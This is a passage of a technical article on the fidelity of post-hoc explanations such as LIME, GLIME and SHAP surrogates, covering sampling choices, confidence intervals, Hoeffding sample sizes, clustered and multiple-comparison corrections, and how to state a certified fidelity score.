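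LIME's weights were meant to solve the problem of distance, but they can be too small for the surrogate to fit the data. With 20 patches and LIME's default setting for images, a perturbation that hides half of the patches gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and one that hides a single patch gets about 10⁻⁷. Only two random perturbations in 100,000 hide one patch or none. Nearly all the samples therefore have almost no influence, and the penalty that pulls the surrogate's coefficients towards zero dominates the fit. In tests on 100 ImageNet pictures with 2,048 samples each, the surrogate was almost constant and its R² was close to zero.

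GLIME is a framework that lets the user choose the sampling distribution. One version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps LIME's neighbourhood but draws close perturbations more often instead of giving them higher weights. Its explanations converge to the same limit as LIME's with far fewer samples. Tan and colleagues report that it gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples, whereas LIME was still unstable with over 2,000.

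GLIME-Binomial's stability figures are misleadingly high at the default setting. According to the formula in the paper, the method hides any given patch about once in nine million draws at that setting, so nearly every sample is the unaltered picture and different seeds agree, as expected. In one set of tests with 1,024 samples, the overlap between the top 20 patches from different seeds was 0.998 (1 is complete overlap). At a wider setting, where the method does hide patches, the overlap was 0.77.

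Another version, GLIME-Gauss, changes the neighbourhood by adding random noise to the original in all directions, so it needs no reference and its samples stay close. Its overlap in the same tests was about 0.91 at both settings, which is better evidence of stability. Its R² was also higher than LIME's, but LIME's R² was measured on LIME's own perturbations, so the two values come from different neighbourhoods.

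Tan and colleagues also measured fidelity within balls of different sizes around the original input, using three kinds of noise. Fidelity tended to peak at a radius larger than the spread of the noise, and different kinds of noise did best at different radii. Before choosing a sampler, the user therefore has to decide how large a neighbourhood the explanation should cover.

### Later samplers

Many other variants of LIME change how it samples, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys them. Some draw more inputs near the boundary between two classes, and others use a neural network to generate realistic inputs. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) finds that LIME's random perturbations of an image produce too few outputs in part of the model's output range. It therefore divides the perturbations into strata and samples from each, with a correction that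 keeps the result unbiased.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) show in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* how much a fidelity score can change with the size of the neighbourhood. They compared LIME with LEMON, which samples directly from a ball around the input, and with their own HF-LIME, which samples the same way but fits a surrogate made of several linear pieces. For each explained input, they drew 50,000 test inputs from the neighbourhood and computed the typical gap between the surrogate's probability and the model's. They tested all three explainers on the same distribution, so the comparison is fair at any one neighbourhood size.

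For one model trained on wine data, LIME's error rose from 0.009 in the smallest neighbourhood to 0.848 in the largest, while HF-LIME's rose from 0.003 to 0.226. Comparing LIME's error in the smallest neighbourhood with HF-LIME's in the largest would therefore favour the wrong explainer. The low errors in the smallest neighbourhood are also not very impressive, because a model's output often changes so little over a short distance that a constant would approximate it well. Shrestha and colleagues add that LIME's default width for tabular data is too large to count as local.

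The parameter σ, which sets the neighbourhood's size, can be misread because its effect differs between methods. A larger σ widens the neighbourhood in LIME, but in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) it concentrates the distribution on the explained input, with σ = 0 giving the uniform distribution over the whole input space.

### Artificial inputs and real decisions

A local sampler can still produce unrealistic inputs. A photograph with random noise on every pixel is close to the original, but cameras don't produce such images, or images with grey patches. A model can behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, so even an accurate fidelity score may not reflect how the model makes decisions on real inputs.

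One response is to change the model's training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained a language model called Steerling-8B partly by masking words and having it fill them in. Because masks appear in the training data, an evaluator can use one to remove a word without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. Someone who has to explain an existing model can instead use real data, constraints that exclude impossible inputs, or a separate score on real cases to compare with the score on perturbations.

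No statistical procedure can determine which distribution is right. Shanklin and colleagues treat the distribution as part of the definition of a faithfulness score, and argue that the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose and the rules that govern it. Their example is the notice American lenders must send giving their principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by replacing the applicant's values with those of an approved reference profile, and illustrated this with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the line between approval and refusal, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short. One method in the official guidance likewise compares applicants with people at or just above the passing score.

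*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the distribution of the perturbations and any constraints that keep them realistic. For the lender's score of 0.90, it would be enough to write "uniform over all combinations of 20 yes/no features, none excluded".

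## Estimating the error of a score from a fixed sample

If an analyst draws perturbations independently and the surrogate agrees with the model on each with probability ρ, the number of agreements in n draws follows a binomial distribution. Given ρ, the analyst can calculate how often a sample will mislead. For example, a surrogate that disagrees with the model on a tenth of the neighbourhood (ρ = 0.90) still gets a perfect score in 35% of ten-draw samples (0.9¹⁰).

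The analyst has the opposite problem, since the score ρ̂ is known and ρ isn't. The usual measure of the gap is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the two:

SE = √(ρ̂(1 − ρ̂) ÷ n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score in tests of language models. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For 90 agreements in 100 draws, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, and the interval runs from 0.84 to 0.96. This formula applies only to shares. For numerical fidelity, the standard error is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by √n. If that standard deviation is 0.05 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.005, whereas the formula for shares would give 0.03 for an average of 0.90. Miller found that the technical report on the Llama 3 models made the mistake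 of using the formula for shares on other kinds of scores.

The factor 1.96 comes from a normal approximation, which fails in small samples. For nine agreements in ten draws, the interval would run from 0.71 to an impossible 1.09. For ten in ten, the standard error is zero, so the interval would contain only the value 1.

An exact interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the value of ρ at which the chance of seeing at least the observed number of agreements is 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which the chance of seeing at most that number is 2.5%. For ten agreements in ten draws, the exact interval runs from 0.69 to 1. The table shows the intervals for an observed score of 0.90.

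| Draws | Agreements | Exact 95% interval for ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.555–0.997 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.824–0.951 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.880–0.918 |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.891–0.908 |

In the lending example, two people drew 100 applications each and reported 0.93 and 0.86. Their exact intervals are 0.861–0.971 and 0.776–0.921. The intervals overlap and both contain the true value, 0.90.

### Choosing the sample size beforehand

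To guarantee a certain precision, the analyst has to choose n before drawing. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works whatever ρ is. For n independent values between 0 and 1,

P(|ρ̂ − ρ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the chance that the score misses by ε or more. The factor 2 is there because the score can be too high or too low. The failure probability is at most δ if the right side is at most δ. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

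n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

With an absolute tolerance of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the required sample is 3.689 ÷ 0.005, which rounds up to 738 draws. A tolerance of 0.01 with the same δ takes 18,445 draws, because a tolerance five times smaller requires 25 times the sample. At the original tolerance, raising the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 only about doubles the sample, from 738 to 1,521.

The number of features does not appear in the formula. Each draw produces one comparison that agrees with probability ρ, whether the neighbourhood contains a million applications or a billion billion. A lender with 60 features therefore needs the same 738 draws as a lender with 20, although it may need more perturbations to fit the surrogate.

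The number of draws needed depends on the range of the values. Class agreement and numerical fidelity both lie between 0 and 1, but the squared errors in an infidelity score can be larger. If they can reach 4, the same absolute tolerance requires 16 times as many draws. If the analyst can't name an upper limit, the inequality doesn't apply.

Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, ρ = 0.5. If ρ = 0.90, about 140 draws would be enough for a tolerance of 0.05 under the normal approximation. But planning for 140 draws assumes that fidelity is high before it has been measured.

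### Ranking two explanations

Suppose two explanations have true fidelities of 0.90 and 0.92, and each is scored on its own 100 independent draws. The worse one scores higher in roughly three runs in ten, and the two tie in another 9%. Reducing the chance of a reversed ranking to 5% takes about 1,100 draws for each explanation.

A wrong ranking matters because two attribution methods may give the user quite different reasons for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

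Testing both surrogates on the same perturbations makes the ranking more reliable. Miller recommends this for comparing language models, where both models answer the same questions and the analyst calculates the standard error from the per-question differences. Suppose both surrogates are wrong on 7% of the neighbourhood, only the worse one is wrong on another 3%, and only the better one is wrong on a further 1%. Their true fidelities are again 0.90 and 0.92. With 100 shared draws, the worse one now scores higher in only about 9% of runs, because the cases that both get wrong no longer add noise to the comparison. Sharing also halves the number of queries to the model, since one query per perturbation serves both surrogates.

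### Scoring on the samples that fitted the surrogate

These calculations assume that the analyst fixed the surrogate and the sample size before drawing the sample, and that the draws are independent. Four common practices violate these assumptions, and the analyst cannot detect the violation from the simple interval alone.

Calculating the score on the same perturbations that the explainer used to fit the surrogate, as LIME does with its R², tends to make the score too high, because the surrogate has fitted chance patterns in that sample. The error can be large when there are few perturbations. If a model's outputs are unrelated to 20 features, an ordinary linear fit to 100 perturbations still has an average R² of about 0.20. With 5,000 perturbations, the average is 0.004.

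The remedy is to draw a fresh sample for the score. With perturbations, this only takes more queries to the model, but with real data the analyst has to set cases aside from the start. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with film reviews in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They fitted their classifiers on 47,144 sentences, chose settings on another 10,102, and calculated all attributions and faithfulness scores on a further 10,103. They also warn that their reported accuracy for one classifier is slightly too high, because they selected its input features on the same sentences they used to measure its accuracy.

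### Reporting the best of many explainers

Trying many explainers and reporting the best score has the same effect as trying many regions. If 20 explainers all have a true fidelity of 0.90 and each is scored on 100 independent draws, the highest score averages about 0.95. An ordinary interval around that score doesn't account for its being the highest of 20. The same problem arises when reporting the best score from 20 random seeds or 20 kernel widths.

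A fresh sample for the winner again solves the problem. Alternatively, the analyst can make all 20 scores accurate at once by dividing δ among them. For m candidates, Hoeffding's formula becomes

n ≥ ln(2m/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

With m = 20 and ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 1,337 draws instead of 738. With probability at least 95%, all 20 scores are then within 0.05 of their true values, including the highest. The 20 samples need not be independent of one another, so if the explainers cover the same neighbourhood, they can share one set of 1,337 perturbations, and the comparison takes 1,337 queries in total.

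### Sampling until the score looks good

With ρ = 0.90 and n fixed at 100, about 6% of runs give a score of 0.95 or more. If the analyst instead checks the running score after every 20 draws and stops as soon as it reaches 0.95, or at 100 draws if it never does, the chance of reporting at least 0.95 rises to about 45%. Most of this is the 39% chance of stopping at the first check.

Recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after every draw does not help, because an analyst who kept drawing indefinitely would be certain to eventually get an interval that excludes the true fidelity.

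Fixing n prevents this. An analyst who wants to look early can instead plan the looks in advance and divide δ among them, for example by allowing a failure probability of 0.01 at each of five looks. Some stopping rules remain valid however often the analyst looks.

### Treating related perturbations as independent

Suppose the lender wants the average fidelity of its explanations across all applicants. It explains 100 applicants and draws ten perturbations around each, which gives 1,000 comparisons. But each applicant has a different surrogate, and a bad surrogate tends to fail on several of its ten perturbations. If the correlation between two comparisons for the same applicant is 0.3, the variance of the average is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what 1,000 independent comparisons would give, so the sample is only as informative as about 270 independent ones. If the lender explains a single applicant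 and draws every perturbation independently, the comparisons don't have this correlation.

Miller shows how much correlation between questions can increase the standard error in tests of language models. DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its ordinary standard error was 0.44 points, but the clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between questions on the same passage, was 1.34. The clustered error was nearly twice the ordinary one on a test of mathematics questions translated into several languages, but only 10% larger on another reading test. The calculations are decades old, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that implements such methods for evaluations of language models.

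Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) dealt with clustering in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, a study of the explanations language models give for their own answers. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention words that change the answer more often than words that don't. They tested 75 models with 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets, but these contained only 9,842, 2,194 and 999 original questions. In the smallest, each question appeared with about 20 different insertions.

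Insertions into the same question give related results, so ordinary intervals would have been too narrow. Some of the scores are also correlations, for which the standard formula for clustered errors does not work directly. Siegel and colleagues used a clustered bootstrap instead:

1. Draw questions at random from the dataset, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Keep all the insertions that belong to each drawn question, counting them twice if the question comes up twice.
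3. Recalculate the score.
4. Repeat this 100 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The lender could do the same by resampling applicants instead of perturbations. It should probably repeat the procedure more than 100 times, because with 100 repetitions only the two or three most extreme results determine each end of the interval.

A large sample of insertions can also contain few informative ones. On the smallest dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer, which leaves about 280 of the 20,000 for estimating how often its explanations mention inserted words that change its answer. An anchor's precision has a similar limitation, because it is estimated only from perturbations that satisfy the rule.

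### Correcting for many tests

A benchmark of eight explainers contains 28 pairs. If all eight are equally good and researchers test every pair at the 5% level, they should expect one or two statistically significant differences by chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed show how much correcting for these multiple comparisons can change the results.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Theirs had 32,768 features and took its input from one layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP and other methods to score each feature's importance to the classifier. Then they changed features inside the language model and measured how much its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. If the scores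 are faithful to the language model, changing high-scoring features should have large effects.

Their uncorrected tables held more than 30 tests, two of which had a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real relationship, so 30 tests would produce one or two such values by chance on average. They therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the results with the k smallest p-values. Under standard conditions, this limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5%.

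In the main evaluation, which covered 116 features, they report that four of eight tests survived for a linear classifier and two of seven for a small neural network. The count of four is too high because SHAP and two gradient-based methods give mathematically identical scores for a linear classifier, so one result appears three times. Two of four distinct tests survived. The repetition does not change which results pass, because SHAP's correlation has the same corrected value, 0.011, with or without the duplicates.

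SHAP's surviving correlations with the size of the effects were distinguishable from zero but weak, at 0.26 and 0.28. For the neural network, the result also depended on where the researchers changed the features. Two tests survived when they changed features only at the last word position, and none did when they changed them at every position. The weak correlations don't prove that SHAP misdescribed the classifiers, because the researchers measured the effects on the language model, which may use the features differently.

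The study also shows how unreliable a small sample can be. With one random draw of 20 features, SHAP's correlation for the linear classifier was −0.08, while all 116 features gave 0.24 under the same intervention. Across ten such draws, none of the 80 tests for the linear classifier or the 70 for the neural network was significant after correction. This is weak evidence against a relationship, because 20 features are too few to detect a correlation of 0.25 reliably. The average correlation over the ten draws was 0.26, with an interval of 0.15 to 0.38. But ten draws of 20 from 116 features must overlap, so that interval is probably too narrow.

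### Why a sampled maximum is too low

None of these methods gives a sample size for max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation near an input. The largest change found by sampling is below the true maximum unless a draw hits the worst point, and adding draws can raise this estimate but never lower it.

A sample shows how common changes larger than those observed could be. If such changes occupy a share q of the region, n random draws miss all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1%, ten draws miss them 90% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes 299 draws. After ten draws, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that changes above the largest one observed occupy at most 26% of the region, but not how large those changes are.

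The number of features can matter a great deal here, although it was irrelevant for an average. Suppose an explanation changes sharply only for steps within 45 degrees of one direction. One random step in four qualifies with two features, but only about one in 40 billion does with 64 features, the number in the digit images on which Gajewski and colleagues measured max-sensitivity from ten samples.

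A search for the worst step often finds a worse one than random draws do, but it can still miss the true maximum. Figures from either method are best read as lower limits on that maximum. An upper limit requires a guarantee that holds at every point.

The rule that a sampled maximum is too low has one exception. If the explainer is random, as LIME is, two explanations can differ even when the inputs are identical. This noise adds to the measured changes, so the largest can exceed the true maximum for a noise-free explainer.

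### When the explanation itself varies

An interval around a fidelity score describes the uncertainty in the score of one fixed surrogate, not how much the surrogate would change if the explainer were run again. LIME might return almost identical weights on every run with a million perturbations, even if the surrogate's fidelity is only 0.60. With 100 perturbations, two runs might name different features as the most important while both surrogates score 0.90.

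Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty with Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP. They describe the model's output y on a perturbation z as

y = φ·z + e

where φ is the vector of weights and e is the error of the linear surrogate, which they treat as random noise with a larger variance for perturbations that carry less weight. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP return a range of plausible values for each weight, called a credible interval, and a separate estimate of the size of e. As the number of perturbations grows, the intervals for the weights shrink towards zero. The error does not, because it converges to whatever mismatch remains between the model and the best-fitting linear function.

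In one example from a dataset of criminal records, the intervals after 100 perturbations overlapped so much that it was unclear which feature mattered most. After 2,000 perturbations, one feature clearly ranked first.

Treating e as random noise is a simplification, since a fixed model always gives the same output for the same perturbation. Slack and colleagues therefore tested the method by computing 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and counting how often these contained the weights that the same method gave with 10,000. Across the datasets and image classes, the share was between 91.4% and 97.2% for BayesLIME and between 87.9% and 98.4% for BayesSHAP. The intervals are roughly right on average, though at worst BayesSHAP missed 12% of the time instead of 5%. These results are experimental, so they may not hold for other models.

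The same framework estimates how many more perturbations an explanation needs. The user runs a small number S, then calculates

G = 4s² ÷ (π̄ · (W/1.96)²) − S

Here s² is the weighted squared error of the surrogate so far, π̄ is the average weight of the perturbations, and W is the acceptable half-width of a 95% interval. With s² = 0.01, π̄ = 0.5, W = 0.02 and S = 200, the explanation needs about 570 more perturbations. Halving W raises this to about 2,900.

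For images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimated sample sizes ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter ones, and the intervals were close to the requested width. These results are good evidence against using one default sample size for every input, at least when the goal is stable weights.

Slack and colleagues also use fewer queries by choosing perturbations whose outputs the surrogate is least sure about. In one test on pictures of French bulldogs, the fit stabilised after a couple of hundred queries instead of more than 1,000. An analyst who uses this method should not calculate fidelity on the chosen perturbations, because they are not a random sample of the neighbourhood.

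Two models can predict almost equally well and have very different explanations, so even a perfectly stable explanation may depend on which model the developer happened to train. This doesn't matter to someone auditing one particular model, but it does to a scientist who wants to learn about the process that produced the data. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, therefore construct a set of explanations that contains, with a stated probability, the explanation of the best possible model, even though nobody knows which model that is.

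Refitting the model on random parts of the data and reporting the spread of the explanations is not enough. Marx and colleagues constructed an artificial example with three features, in which only the first affected the outcome but the second was closely correlated with the first. When they refitted a linear model on 100 subsamples, the explanations consistently understated the importance of the first feature, so the spread between them gave a misleading impression of the uncertainty.

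One of their methods instead keeps every model whose error on the data is within a calculated margin of the lowest error, and reports the smallest and largest importance that a feature has in any of them. The guarantee holds only if the class of models is simple enough and the search finds both extremes exactly. In practice the search is approximate and can miss the extremes, so the reported range can be too narrow, just as a sampled maximum is too low.

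## Stating what a certified score must guarantee

An error bound becomes a certificate only when the analyst states exactly what it applies to. A complete certificate has this form:

> Under these assumptions, the stated quantity for this model, this explanation and this neighbourhood lies within ε of the reported value, except with probability δ.

The lender's analyst could fill it in as follows. The model is the classifier in use on 1 March, the explanation is the surrogate saved for one particular applicant, and the neighbourhood is all combinations of the 20 features, each equally likely. The quantity is the share of applications on which the classifier and surrogate give the same decision. This share is within 0.05 (absolute) of the reported 0.91, except with probability 0.05. The assumptions are that the analyst fixed the surrogate before drawing the 738 applications, and drew them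 independently.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

A certificate must specify the classifier, the surrogate, the neighbourhood and the quantity measured. If the lender retrains the classifier, the old certificate describes a model that no longer makes decisions. "LIME's explanation" does not identify a surrogate, because a second run may return a different one. If the certificate omits the neighbourhood, the same surrogate could have a fidelity of 0.68 for one lender's applicants and 0.99 for another's. If it omits the quantity, a score of 0.91 could mean that the surrogate matches 91% of the classifier's decisions, or that their probabilities differ by 0.09 on average.

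The tolerance ε and the failure probability δ are useful only together. A claim that a score is accurate to within 0.05 means little without δ, because even a score from ten draws falls that close to a true fidelity of 0.90 about 39% of the time. Reporting 95% confidence without ε is also uninformative, since every score is within 1 of the true fidelity.

The assumptions must cover several kinds of error. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) lists four sources of uncertainty in surrogate explanations: the finite number of perturbations, the randomness of the sampling, the surrogate's approximation error, and noise in the model's predictions. The tolerance and failure probability account for chance in the scoring sample, and fidelity measures the approximation error.

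If the model is noisy and can answer the same query differently each time, the usual bounds still hold as long as each answer is independent. But ρ is then the probability of agreement over both the inputs and the noise. If a model gives its less common answer 10% of the time on every input, no fixed surrogate can have a fidelity above 0.90.

### Average fidelity, the failing share and every input

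A certificate can apply to average fidelity, the share of inputs on which the explanation fails, or fidelity at every input. For a classifier, an explanation fails wherever it gives a different class from the model, so the failing share is 1 − ρ. For numerical outputs, the user has to define failure, for example as fidelity below a threshold θ at that input. Average fidelity can then be high even when many inputs fail. If fidelity is 1 on half of the neighbourhood and 0.88 on the other half, the average is 0.94, but half of the inputs fail a threshold of 0.90.

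When every sampled input passes, a short calculation bounds the failing share. Call that share q. The chance that Q independent queries all pass is (1 − q)^Q. If q is larger than 1 − δ^(1/Q), this chance is below δ. So if all Q queries do pass, the analyst can state with confidence 1 − δ that

q ≤ 1 − δ^(1/Q)

With Q = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the failing share is 0.3%. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser limit of 3.9% for the same result. If one of the 1,000 queries fails, the formula behind the 0.3% limit no longer applies, but an exact binomial calculation gives a limit of about 0.47%.

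A limit of 0.3% still allows about 3,100 failing applications in the 20-feature example, so it does not guarantee a correct explanation for every input. Each applicant behind those applications gets a wrong explanation. The analyst would need about 3.1 million random draws to rule out even one failing application with 95% confidence. Checking every application once takes a third as many queries and gives a certain result.

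*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for explanations that select a set of important features. A selection is hard-stable if adding up to r more features never changes the prediction. Its soft stability is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. In one example, an image model correctly classifies a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but predicts "coral reef" when three more patches are added.

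They certify soft stability with Hoeffding's inequality. They also offer a certificate of "hard stability", which requires every sampled addition to pass. But this certificate shows only that a random addition changes the prediction with probability at most ε. In their image experiments, a selection contains a quarter of 196 patches, so there are 529,544 ways to add up to three more. If 299 random additions all pass, at most 1% of all possible additions fail, with 95% confidence. That still allows about 5,300 additions that change the prediction, so the label "hard stability" is misleading.

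An earlier method called MuS establishes hard stability, but only for a modified classifier that averages the original's outputs over copies of the input with randomly hidden features. If each feature stays visible with probability 0.25, MuS can certify additions of at most two features, and Jin and colleagues found that averaging this heavily reduces accuracy.

### Absolute and relative error

A relative tolerance puts the score between (1 − ε)ρ and (1 + ε)ρ. The reader knows the score and wants ρ, so the inequality has to be turned round:

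ρ̂ ÷ (1 + ε) ≤ ρ ≤ ρ̂ ÷ (1 − ε)

Suppose the reported score is 0.98, which Shrotri and colleagues obtained for clients the bank had never contacted, and the relative tolerance is 5%. The lower limit is 0.98 ÷ 1.05 = 0.933. The upper limit is above 1, so it does not narrow the range. The surrogate may therefore disagree with the model on between 0 and 6.7% of the neighbourhood, although a reader who sees 0.98 will probably assume 2%.

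An absolute tolerance of 0.05 gives nearly the same range, 0.93 to 1. For high scores, it matters much more whether the tolerance applies to agreement or to disagreement. With a relative tolerance of 5%, the estimate of a 2% disagreement rate must fall between 1.9% and 2.1%, which takes about 75,000 draws under the normal approximation.

The choice between absolute and relative tolerance matters more for scores without a fixed scale. If a model predicts house prices, switching from dollars to thousands of dollars divides an infidelity score by a million. An absolute tolerance of 0.05 then becomes a million times looser relative to the score, while a relative tolerance of 5% is unaffected.

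### One-sided bounds and the right to refuse

A user who only has to accept or reject an explanation needs a lower bound on its fidelity. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a bound. Its models are neural networks that classify sequences, such as daily share prices. Its surrogates are register automata, small machines that read a sequence one value at a time and compare each value with a few stored ones.

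Each candidate surrogate was tested on 600 fresh sequences and rejected if it disagreed with the network on more than 30. By Hoeffding's inequality, a surrogate with a fidelity below 0.90 has at most a 5% chance of passing this test. A two-sided bound with the same tolerance and confidence would require 738 sequences. Users need a two-sided bound when they want to know the fidelity itself, for example to compare two explainers.

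The test is conservative. A surrogate with a true fidelity of 0.93 exceeds the 0.90 threshold but passes only about 3% of the time, so failing the test is not evidence of a fidelity below 0.90.

A method must also be able to return "no certificate". Otherwise it has to produce a number even when it can't support one, or when a precise number would waste queries. Shrotri and colleagues argue that nobody needs to know whether a very low fidelity is 0.05 or 0.01, since the explanation is unacceptable either way. Their procedure therefore takes a threshold from the user. With a threshold of 0.50 and ε = 0.05, it returns "no certificate" for a surrogate whose fidelity is 0.45 or less and an estimate for one whose fidelity is 0.55 or more, each with high probability. Between these values it may do either. A "no certificate" result therefore shows, with the stated confidence, that fidelity is below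 0.55.

Hong and colleagues give an example in which refusing to certify is justified. A rule for spotting upward trends classifies two stretches of the S&P 500 from 2024 as rising. The last price in the first stretch could fall to the previous low before the classification changed, while the slightest drop in the last price of the second would change it. Their method can certify a stable surrogate around the first stretch, but for the second it returns a nearby price sequence that changes the classification.

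### Deterministic proofs

Querying every input gives the exact score with zero failure probability. When there are too many inputs to query, a deterministic proof has to use the model's structure.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes such a proof for models whose output is a sum of components, each with its own group of features. The explanation is a set of features to hold fixed, and it is sufficient if the output stays within a chosen tolerance of the original for all permitted values of the other features. The method finds the largest rise and the largest fall that each component can cause, then adds up the rises and the falls separately. Both totals must be within the tolerance.

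Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and three components can raise the output by at most 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and lower it by at most 0.01 each. The falls add up to 0.03, but the rises add up to 0.07, which exceeds the tolerance, so the explanation doesn't qualify. If the components share features, the largest rises may not be possible at the same time, so the method can reject a sufficient explanation, though it never accepts an insufficient one.

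Another approach is to require the surrogate to give the same output as the model at every input. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with empirical fidelity, which is measured on finitely many points. For example, the "born-again trees" algorithm replaces an ensemble with the smallest single tree that gives the same answers everywhere, though that tree may still be too large for a person to read.

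According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024), complexity results show that generating explanations that are both interpretable and faithful is intractable for most non-trivial models, which rules out strong guarantees except in very restricted cases. But estimating the average fidelity of an existing surrogate is much easier. It takes the same 738 draws for any model, and the certificate is just as valid when the score is low.

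Some certificates combine both kinds of proof. Hong and colleagues use an exact algorithm to check whether a small change to a sequence can change the automaton's answer. They can run it only on sampled sequences, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic. If the algorithm finds no instability among the 600 samples where the automaton and network agree, the failing-share bound is 0.5% with 95% confidence. Hong and colleagues point out that this guarantee applies to the automaton, and that the network may still change its answer close to the same sequence.

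### One explanation or a whole explainer

An explainer that does well on average can still explain a particular input badly. In *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) study rules like those of Anchors and define a rule's precision error as one minus its precision. An abductive explanation of a single input has no precision error, but may need too many features to be readable. A (k, ε)-probabilistic explanation uses at most k features and has a precision error of at most ε. They judge the explainer itself, however, by its average precision error over random inputs.

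As Koriche and colleagues note, with Markov's inequality, that average limits the share of inputs that can have large errors. If the average error is 0.02, at most 20% of inputs can have an error above 0.10, though the inequality does not identify which ones.

To certify the average fidelity of an explainer, the lender could pick 738 applicants at random, explain each one and test each surrogate on a single fresh perturbation. This makes the comparisons independent, but at LIME's default of 5,000 samples, the explanations alone take about 3.7 million queries. If the lender wants 1,000 separate certificates that all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, it has to divide δ among them, and each certificate takes 2,120 queries instead of 738.

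### Guarantees for a surrogate chosen from data

An analyst who has fitted a surrogate normally needs a fresh sample to score it. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory lets the analyst use the fitting sample instead, because its bounds hold for every surrogate the analyst could have chosen.

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to decision trees in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*. Their "probabilistic fidelity" is ρ under an arbitrary distribution, the probability that the tree and the model agree on an example drawn from that distribution.

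The standard bound extends the failing-share calculation to many candidates. A tree with a failing share above ε agrees with the model on m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If the analyst chooses from |H| possible trees, the chance that any tree this bad makes no mistakes is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) ÷ ε

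With that many examples, every tree that makes no mistakes on them has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − δ. This includes whichever one the analyst picks.

Fitted trees usually make a few mistakes, so Ozaki and colleagues extended the bound to trees with at most k:

m ≥ (1/ε) · [ln(|H| · (k + 1) · ε^(1−k) / δ) + k] + k

The sample must also contain at least k/ε examples. For trees with three internal nodes, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 124 examples for k = 0 and 204 for k = 5.

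One step of their proof fails when k = 0, which is why the formula gives 124 where the standard bound gives 133. The smaller figure is still safe here because using (1 − ε)^m directly requires only 119 examples, but for small ε the formula gives too few examples for the argument to hold. They also assume that the model itself is equivalent to one of the possible trees. The standard bound holds without this assumption, but there may then be no tree with few enough mistakes to qualify.

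They tested the method on four language models, BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes each. Each model filled the blank in sentences such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer" with "she" or "he". Five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations give 22 yes/no features and 360 sentences. For each model they extracted 16 trees, varying the number of nodes and k.

Occupation was the most important feature for predicting the pronoun. The most frequent rule in the trees was that a nurse is female, followed by the rule that an industrialist is male. These results match an earlier study of gender bias in the same models.

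The evidence for the fidelity guarantee is weaker. Training error was below 0.2 for every model, which Ozaki and colleagues describe as consistent with their theorem. But the theorem concerns error over the whole distribution and covers only trees with at most k mistakes. A tree that is wrong on 30 of 204 examples (a training error of 0.15) gets no guarantee for k = 5. Trees needed 18 internal nodes to meet the limit of zero mistakes for all four models, and at least ten to meet the limit of five. A qualifying tree is guaranteed a fidelity of only 0.80, with 90% confidence.

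The experiment also didn't need a probabilistic guarantee. Only 360 different sentences exist, and six of the 16 sample sizes are larger than that. Querying each sentence once would have given the exact fidelity of every tree.

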